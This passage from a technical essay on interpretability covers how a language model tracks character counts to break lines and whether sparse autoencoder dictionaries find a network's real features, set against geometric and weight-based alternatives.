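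To check that the model uses this subspace, they removed it from one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere, and removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect. They also changed the count directly. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for a count of *c*, the new activation vector is

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Making this change at three early layers, within the six dimensions only, was enough to change whether the model broke the line after "called".

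Altogether the study uses four views of the count:

| View | How it gives the count | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the mechanism |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation vector's position in the subspace | Interventions |
| Curve (feature manifold) | The nearest point on the curve | Seeing how heads build and transform the count |
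| 150 probes, one per count | A probability for each count | Analysing the weights of attention heads |

The probes are typically off by about five characters, so the count is somewhat noisy. This fits the broad ranges of the features.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the tokens that end them, on a similar curve with its own family of features. An attention head can compare the two numbers. It applies one linear map to the current token's activation vector to get a query, and another to each earlier token's activation vector to get a key. It then attends most to tokens whose key has a large dot product with the query.

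In terms of features, the comparison is a list of pairs, each with a query feature and a key feature. In the aluminum example, the most important query feature was "the current count is 35 to 50" and the most important key feature was "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". When such pairs match, the head attends to the line break and activates a feature that detects the approaching edge.

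In the geometric description, the head rotates one curve onto the other, with an offset. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2° on a circle, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that turns counts forward by 16° gives the highest possible score to this pair and to any other pair in which the width exceeds the count by eight. With the same count, a width of 60 would still score cos 20°, or 0.94, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to separate the two widths well. Using three planes at equal strength would lower that score to 0.74.

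The head could not make this comparison if the model stored the count and the width as lengths along a single direction, because their dot product would be proportional to count × width. A count of 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 6,300 with a width of 150, so the head would always attend most to the widest line.

The measured weights fit the rotation well. Gurnee and colleagues found that before the head's linear maps, the probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 and matched best when the count equaled the width. After those maps, they found similarities close to 1, and the directions matched best when the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

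One such head can't separate all the relevant distances, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses about three in a layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a curve that does separate these distances, and two dimensions hold 92 per cent of its variance. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be others. Replacing the position on this two-dimensional curve also changed whether the model broke the line.

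They also tested the role of attention by inserting the string "@@" into the aluminum example. This string marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code, and some heads that measure lines also attend to it. Inserting it drew those heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and nearly all of the few with a large effect were code symbols or delimiters. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it is equally consistent with describing the mechanism as a list of feature pairs or as a rotation.

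### Deciding whether the word fits

The features that detect the edge of the line appear about a third of the way through the network and do not depend on the next word. Much later, "break predictor" features are active only if the next word is too long for the remaining space. In the aluminum example, the two largest inputs to the break predictor were a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching edge. Other features suppress a break when the word just fits.

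For the geometric account, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors about 90 per cent of the way through the network, for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two variables lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and their curves are now only slightly bent. If we treat them as straight, with directions *u* and *v* of length one at right angles, then *i* characters remaining and a next word of length *j* contribute *iu* + *jv*. A circuit that reads along *v* − *u* receives

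$$(v - u)\cdot(iu + jv) = j - i.$$

The difference is 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin". The model should break the line when the difference is positive, so a plane separates the two cases.

On real text, the plane found from the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning there was a 91 per cent chance that a randomly chosen position where the line should break scored higher than one where it should not. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Others may come from parts of the mechanism that the plane leaves out, such as the handling of words that span several tokens. The study does not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

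### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

Gurnee and colleagues call features and geometry dual descriptions of the same object. The features divide the curve into overlapping pieces, and the curve shows how the features fit together. They argue that the feature description is true but carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple operation into many small interactions. With ten count features and ten width features, describing one comparison head would take a hundred weights, while describing it as a rotation takes only an offset. Those weights would also look irregular, because features further along the line cover wider ranges.

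The geometric description also has limits. A researcher has to know which variable to look for before averaging activations over its values, and in this study the team learned that from the features. Nobody knows how to draw a similar curve for the part of the computation that selects the word "aluminum", and the team described that part only with features.

For the stored count, the two descriptions are roughly equivalent, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The ten features rebuild the curve, and the interventions changed both together, so those experiments give no reason to prefer either one. Crosscoders of different sizes found very similar ranges, which the researchers take as a sign that this way of dividing the curve is "in some sense canonical". This makes it unlikely that the ranges are an accident of dictionary size, but they could still come from the method,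 because the crosscoders share a training objective that rewards sparse features. The division also wasn't perfectly stable. Three features covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, one for lines of any width, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the edge.

In the comparison step, however, the geometry adds a fact that the list of features leaves out. For most strongly curved arrangements of 150 points in a few dimensions, no linear map can slide the whole curve along itself. Such a map does exist for an arrangement built from waves, and a wave description of Haiku's curve captures at least 90 per cent of the variance that the same number of principal components would. The range of each feature is not enough to determine which kind of arrangement the model has.

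The head's design also supports the geometric description. A crosscoder computes a feature's value by taking a dot product and then applying a threshold, but an attention head computes its query from the activation vector without applying a threshold first. The point at which a count feature switches on therefore does not affect the comparison. One can still calculate the head's output from the features, but the head's actual input is the activation vector.

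Features have a stronger case for being the simpler description at the final decision. The plane supplies the difference *j* − *i*, but a break predictor is off for every word that fits, which requires a threshold. The break predictor is itself a simple variable, and the geometry explains how the network can compute it from two other variables. So in this one task, which description is simpler depends on the step.

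As with addition, most of these changes occur between layers, so they don't show whether one basis can work for a single layer. A second circuit that uses the same counts would be a better test, and Haiku may have one. When a line ends early, the next word must have been too long to fit. Haiku has features for how much space was left after such a break, which could help it predict a long word. Nobody has yet traced whether this circuit reads the line length along the same directions as the comparison heads.

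### Open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so others have looked for the same representation in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters, and fitted linear probes at each layer:

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
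| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The curve is common but not universal, and model size does not explain the differences between models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more. Linear probe results are also an imperfect guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64 to 75 per cent of breaks correctly, although the probe worked poorly on the Gemma-3 model in the table.

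Unlike in Haiku, the count was easiest to read in later layers, and three dimensions held about as much of the variance as six did in Haiku. The data may explain some of this difference. When every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count. Averages for the count therefore include anything the model stores about the space remaining, which it would compute in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by using lines of different widths. T-Tech also found that the curve in the stronger models turns once in about 155 characters, but this could reflect the length of the lines tested.

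T-Tech projected the average activations of Llama and Gemma-2 onto the directions of selected SAE features and recovered almost the whole curve. This supports the claim that the features and the curve occupy the same subspace. The test is weaker than the Haiku study's, which rebuilt the curve from the features' actual values, because a projection uses whatever coefficients fit best.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and for table column, over 90 per cent of the variance lay in one component. Indentation needed two or three components, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order. The bracket curve may mostly distinguish being inside brackets from being outside, because in the layer of Gemma-2-2B where they compared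 the averages, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions and depth 0 had a separate one.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head's query map rearranges the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances is unchanged. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 to 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads scored almost as high but scrambled the order, so a high score is not evidence of a useful rotation. They did not test whether a head aligns one curve with another, which is the central claim about Haiku.

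*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari) trained a small transformer on synthetic text of one fixed width and found that a counting curve emerged at about the time the model became accurate. Because the width never varies, the model doesn't need to compare two curves, so this setting can't test the rotation either.

The most demanding experiment on an open model changes the curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with three components holding 96.8 per cent of the variance of the averaged activations. Removing those components sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions did not. They then trained two versions of small additions to the weights, one on the correct line breaks and the other only to move the activations closer to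 an ideal helix, without ever seeing a correct answer.

| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, which suggests that the geometry is connected to the computation. But the model with the best helix was not the best at breaking lines. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell to 12.9 at best. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Month arithmetic showed the same pattern. Training on ideal number circles raised accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37. The original Llama needs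 the helix to count characters, but most of what the training improved lies outside the helix's three dimensions.

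## What dictionaries learned from activations find

Gurnee and colleagues needed a learned dictionary to discover which variables Haiku uses to break lines. The dictionary's features fitted the mechanism well, but the way researchers train dictionaries doesn't guarantee this. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods which decompose each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, which can differ from the features of the model.

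Features of the activations are the variables that best explain the statistics of the activation vectors. One could define them as the list of variables that describes those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables its computation uses. One could similarly define them as the list that gives a graph of the whole model with the fewest edges.

The two lists can differ because activations preserve regularities in the data that the model does not use. Suppose the inputs to a small network are pairs (*x*, *y*) that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes *x* and *y* independently. Its activations also lie on a curve, and a dictionary trained on them would describe that curve even though no part of the network uses it.

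### A curve in 500 pieces

Even when the model uses a curve, the dictionary may divide it differently from the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space and an SAE that covers it with 500 features, each active on one short piece. The model's circuits read the same curve along only 100 directions, with coarse resolution in most places but very fine resolution where small differences matter.

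For example, suppose the curve is 1,000 units long and the dictionary divides it into 500 equal pieces of two units each. Suppose also that the model uses 50 of its directions for one crucial stretch of ten units and the other 50 for the remaining 990. In the crucial stretch, each dictionary piece blurs together ten of the model's directions. Everywhere else, the dictionary splits each of the model's directions into about ten pieces. A larger dictionary would fix the blurring but make the splitting worse.

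The SAE has no way to find the right division because its training objective ignores what later layers use. The objective depends instead on how often the activations fall on each part of the curve. In GPT-2, SAEs trained on the activations that enter the first layer find such a set of features, which divides up the curve for a token's position in the text. This example doesn't show whether GPT-2's own circuits divide that curve differently.

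### Blue squares

The other main example uses coloured shapes, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with three colours and three shapes. Suppose the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, and that later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds every vector exactly with two active features. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, does so with one. The sparsity penalty per vector is 2λ with six features and λ with nine, so training favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square".

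A circuit that reads "blue" would have one connection in the smaller dictionary. In the larger one, it would have three, from "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and it would have a hundred connections if there were a hundred shapes.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. In the comments on the post, the authors describe two families of nine features each, with about three active in each family at a time. Separate features then need a dictionary of 18 with six active, while combinations need a dictionary of 81 with nine active. If *m* features are active in each family, the penalty is proportional to 2*m* for separate features and *m*² for combinations, so it favours combinations when *m* is below 2 and separate features when *m* is above 2. But the model could be using the other option in either case, because the SAE's result depends on how many things occur together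 in the text rather than on how the model's weights use them.

### Objections in the comments

One commenter suggested checking each feature by intervening on it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this gives evidence that a feature has an effect, but doubt that it can distinguish a feature of the model from a direction close to one. If a circuit reads along one direction, an equal push along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it has 90 per cent of the effect.

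Another objection was that there is no need to look at later layers, because the activations already show that colour and shape can vary separately. The reply was that this shows only that the two can be split, and that the model might still use combinations of them.

A commenter questioned whether the wrong division does any harm, arguing that "red square" and "red circle" contain the right information, and that adding up the effects of all the red features gives the effect of "red". The reply, as with the animals and their attributes, was that the same defence would justify using raw neurons, and that working out how to combine neurons into the model's features is the whole job of a decomposition. The commenter answered that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing how it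 divides them up.

That seems right for monitoring a model. It is less helpful for understanding how the model computes its answer, since the dictionary would show a hundred connections where the model has one.

The authors agreed with a commenter that their argument was not conclusive. The examples show what could go wrong, but whether it does depends on how real dictionaries behave. They also agreed that basic transcoders and crosscoders have similar problems. For instance, if a layer only rotates a curve without using it, a crosscoder trained on both sides of the layer would still cut the curve into pieces.

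### Larger dictionaries

If activations had one correct list of features, one might expect SAEs to converge on it as they grow. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

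SAE stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger dictionary. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates information that was already there, as when a bear is represented by both "bear" and "furry" plus "large". In GPT-2, adding a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7, and usually made it worse if the similarity was higher.

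By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had nothing similar. On text where this feature was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. By adding the new features and swapping the overlapping ones, the researchers could gradually expand a dictionary from 768 features to 12,288, and the reconstruction improved on average at each step. So the smaller dictionaries were missing some features entirely, in addition to being less detailed.

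A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's dictionary instead of on activations, to test whether that dictionary's features are atomic. A meta-SAE with 2,304 features rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary from about four of its own. The direction for Einstein, for example, was partly a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on the activations.

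The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. By a rough estimate, it would explain only about a tenth if the directions were random, so the structure is real. But the other 45 per cent may include what is specific to Einstein, and the model doesn't necessarily split a direction just because a meta-SAE can. Like Bushnaq's elephant, Einstein could be a sum of attributes and still be what a circuit reads. The result is good evidence against a canonical dictionary at any one size, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" isn't a feature of the model.

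Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries.

### Different random seeds

The remaining requirement is uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

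SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, and other counts for GPT-2 put the shared features above 90 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the type and size of the SAE, as Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with older designs and smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, while allowing more active features reduced it. Another possible reason is that two SAEs can perform equally well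 with different features, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026) suggests.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher with only that other SAE might never have learned of the citation feature.

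Counting unmatched features probably exaggerates how much dictionaries from different training runs differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. Most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but represented it with different directions.

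A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

The directions within each set have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the two sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs would share no features.

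### What each design assumes

Differences between SAE designs also cause disagreement. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each design assumes from the region of activation space where a dictionary feature is active. The feature can stand for one concept only if this region matches the region where the concept occurs.

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active wherever its weighted sum is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU SAE raises the threshold but keeps the boundary flat. Using either one therefore means assuming that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values for each input, so whether a feature is active depends on the values of the others, and the active regions are wedges that spread out from a point. Using it means assuming that concepts differ in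 angle and, because *k* is the same for every input, that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

If a network stores three concepts at lengths 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, no single ReLU feature can stand for the middle one, because a threshold that turns on at length 2 is also on at length 3. A rule based on angles can't separate any of the three. There is some evidence that small recurrent networks store sequences this way. Concepts also differ in how many dimensions they need. One direction may be enough for truth, but not for the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

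Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, that allows for both complications, and report that it finds concepts the standard designs miss. But in a later comparison on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while most standard designs explained around 85 per cent.

### Capturing a manifold

That comparison comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which examines what SAEs do when the variables in a network are curved. They start from a model of activations called the additive mixture of manifolds:

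$$a = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here *S* is the short list of variables present in the input, $m_i$ is the value of variable *i*, and $f_i$ maps that value to the point in activation space that represents it. For a text about a Monday in 1994, the activation vector might be a point on the weekday circle plus a point on a curve for years. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the model reduces to the usual picture of features as directions. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks fit the model exactly. The model keeps a weaker form of Bushnaq's third assumption, since whole manifolds rather than single directions now have to add up to the activation vector.

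An SAE captures a manifold if one small group *G* of dictionary directions $d_i$, with values $z_i$, is enough to rebuild every point *x* on it:

$$\Big\lVert\, x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

The group can have no more directions than the flat space around the manifold has dimensions. A circle has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so it needs two directions, and a helix needs three.

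Their theorem gives conditions under which capture is possible. The dictionary must contain a group of *k* directions that spans exactly the manifold's space, the SAE's reconstruction error must be small, and any two dictionary directions must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. If these conditions hold, an idealised procedure for finding sparse descriptions will rebuild the manifold from that group alone, with an error about as large as the SAE's.

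Real SAEs can easily fail these conditions. Dictionaries often contain clusters of similar directions, like those Engels and colleagues used to find the weekdays, and a single pair that is too similar breaks the condition. The usual SAE also can't use negative values, which the idealised procedure allows. With non-negative values, two directions cover less than half of a plane, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three directions.

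### Tiling and dilution

When an SAE has more features than it needs to capture a manifold, it can give each one a region of its own. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and compare it to the way place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. Tiling takes two forms, shattering and dilution:

| Regime | Features used | Which are active at one point |
|---|---|---|
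| Capture | About as many as the space has dimensions | All of them |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | Many more | A changing subset, with heavy overlap |

They first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed them at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they selected the few dictionary directions that best explained it and checked how much of the manifold the SAE could rebuild with only those.

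Capture was best with about four active features and worse with fewer or more. With many active features, the SAEs showed dilution, meaning that several redundant features responded to each point.

The best setting allows four active directions, too few for the SAE to capture the manifolds fully. The 48 manifolds lie in spaces that average about 2.6 dimensions, so spanning the four present at once would take about ten active directions, and the SAE has only one for each. The test is also easier than a real network in one respect, because all 48 spaces together need about 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available, which leaves little of the crowding that superposition involves.

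For a more realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. Rebuilding a manifold took well over as many features as the number of dimensions it occupies. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The pieces still have some order. On the curve for years, most SAEs had features for the decade and features for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten. This is the opposite of what happens with blue squares, since a separate feature for each year would be sparser. Individual years may be too rare in the training text for SAEs to learn a feature for each one.

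For weekdays, the features mostly responded to one day each, as in GPT-2. This is less clearly a failure. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's weekdays form seven separate clusters, and a circuit that looks up facts about Monday needs a Monday direction. The measure of capture treats the whole circle as the correct unit, so a dictionary that matched such a circuit perfectly would still score poorly.

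### Putting the pieces back together

If SAEs cut a manifold into pieces, researchers can try to reassemble it. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that grouping by direction can fail in every regime, because the directions that capture a manifold may be at right angles to each other, and features that cover different parts of it may point in different directions.

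They look instead at which features are active together, using the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features are associated after accounting for all the others. It is positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for features that exclude each other. The method groups features by the strength of the coupling and ignores its sign, because captured manifolds should give positive couplings and shattered ones negative.

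To compare this with other measures, the researchers took the three best features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions did not separate them. This test used only nine features, but the method also worked without labels on a dictionary of 32,768 features. There it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

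The method is least reliable in dilution, which is where it is most needed. Some couplings within a manifold are then positive and others negative, and features that respond to several things make the groups harder to separate. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add a check that each group is low-dimensional, and they call the whole approach "a workaround, not a solution".

### Larger units or no right dictionary

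These results have two possible interpretations. One is that no dictionary is right, because each is only one of many ways to decompose the same activations. The other is that the right units are larger than single directions, and dictionaries disagree because each splits those units differently.

The instability of SAEs is not strong evidence for the first reading, because an SAE's training objective has many local optima. Different runs could disagree even if the model had a definite list of features. And if the stable features account for most of an SAE's performance, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, different runs agree on much of what matters.

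The second reading explains more of the evidence, including the subspaces that reappear from run to run and a comparison by Bhalla and colleagues. In that comparison, the dictionaries of different SAEs matched poorly overall but gave closely matching positions for points on a given manifold. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve their geometry, which guarantees some match whether or not the model uses the manifold as a unit.

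Grouping features into larger units also doesn't settle which directions the circuits read. In Bushnaq's animal example, successful grouping would recover the fifty-dimensional space that contains the animals. This would be useful, but the animal directions and the attribute directions both lie in that space, so grouping wouldn't help us choose between them.

Grouping can even hide a division that matters. If an SAE has learned nine features for the coloured shapes, no two of them are active at once, so the Ising method would probably put all nine in one group. They span five dimensions, which hold both colour and shape. The group doesn't show that the model treats colour and shape as two variables. If the model didn't, the statistics of the activations would be the same, but the weights that act on those five dimensions would differ.

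## Choosing directions by what the network computes

A method can only tell whether a model treats the colour and shape of a blue square as separate variables if it uses the weights, or the gradients that measure how a small change in one layer affects the next. Some of these methods still look for one basis per layer and change only how they choose it. Others drop the shared basis and let each part of a weight matrix have its own reading direction.

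### One basis per layer, chosen with gradients

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assumed in *The Local Interaction Basis* that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but that these features need not line up with neurons. They knew superposition was the main alternative but chose to test the simpler possibility.

The method works backwards from the output. At each layer, it starts with PCA, drops the directions along which the activations barely vary, and rescales the rest so that the variance is equal in every direction. For each input, it then computes the Jacobian, a table of gradients showing how a small step along each direction changes each feature of the next layer. It stacks these tables for the whole dataset and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. Finally, it drops the directions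 that have almost no effect.

For example, suppose a layer has the coordinates *x* and *y*, and the next layer's two features are 1.8*x* + 2.4*y* and −0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. Each feature depends on both coordinates, so there are four connections. The decomposition gives the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with strengths 3 and 1. Each feature depends on only one of these directions, so two connections remain. PCA alone could not have found them, because after the rescaling the activations vary equally in every direction.

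On a single input, this choice gives the sparsest possible connections. For a whole dataset it is an educated guess, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not proved it is the best. To test it, they ranked the connections by average strength and removed as many of the weakest as they could while keeping the network's accuracy. In a transformer that does modular addition and a small network that classifies photographs, the method isolated the directions that matter for the computation better than PCA did, and the connections were sparser.

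The method did not work on language models. In GPT-2 small and in a model with about a million parameters trained on children's stories, the connections stayed fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Superposition would explain this, and so would circuits that read different bases. For example, suppose "furry", "large", "bear" and "mouse" are directions in one plane, and four circuits each read one of them with equal strength. Every pair of perpendicular directions in that plane then gets the same score and leaves at least two of the circuits with two connections. The method may also have relied on a poor guess about the best basis. The experiment can't distinguish these three explanations.

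### Circuits among plain neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for a fixed basis, without using learned directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found circuits of MLP neurons that are about as small as circuits of SAE features.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the layer's second weight matrix has mixed the neurons and written the result to the residual stream. Those coordinates have no special status, for the same reason that the stream's own coordinates don't. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before that matrix, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. They also replaced the usual method for estimating which units matter.

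Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. For each type of sentence, they ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top *k* as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measured

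$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where *m* is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the right verb leads by 4 in the whole model, by 3.6 with only the circuit, and by 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, which sets only the circuit to its average. A complete circuit leaves a score of 0.

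One estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair by a gradient. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several intermediate activations, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Its replacement, RelP, takes one gradient through a simplified model. For instance, Llama's nonlinearity multiplies its input *x* by a factor σ(*x*) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor fixed at its value for the current input. It does the same with the attention weights. The simplified model is used only to rank the neurons, and the tests are run on the original model.

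Switching from MLP outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Adding RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, and also when the ranking did not use matched pairs of sentences.

Arora and colleagues then repeated an Anthropic case study that had used cross-layer transcoders. The model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city, so it has to work out the state first. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the answer by changing those neurons. Finding intermediate steps in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't always require a learned dictionary.

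A graph of neurons is weaker evidence for a single basis of the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons reading a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their reading directions cannot all belong to one basis. The graph avoids this problem because its nodes are the neurons themselves, not the variables they read from the stream. A small circuit for one narrow task also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning, since the same neurons may do other things in other text.

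A more drastic way to get readable neurons is to train the network with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron is connected to few others. Arora and colleagues mention training for sparse circuits as an alternative to learned dictionaries. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a preferred basis, because rotating the stream can make zero weights nonzero. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0) uses only one coordinate, but a 53° rotation changes its weights to (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons of such a network are readable, then a network can compute in one basis when its training favors this, but an ordinary network, trained without that pressure, may not do so.

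### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition gives up the requirement that all circuits share a basis. It writes a weight matrix *W* as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part takes the dot product of the activation vector *a* with its reading direction $v_c$ and scales its writing direction $u_c$ by the result, so it contributes $(v_c \cdot a)\,u_c$ to the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

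The weekday circle shows why this helps. Suppose a matrix reads the plane of the circle and has three outputs, one for facts about Monday and two for counting forward:

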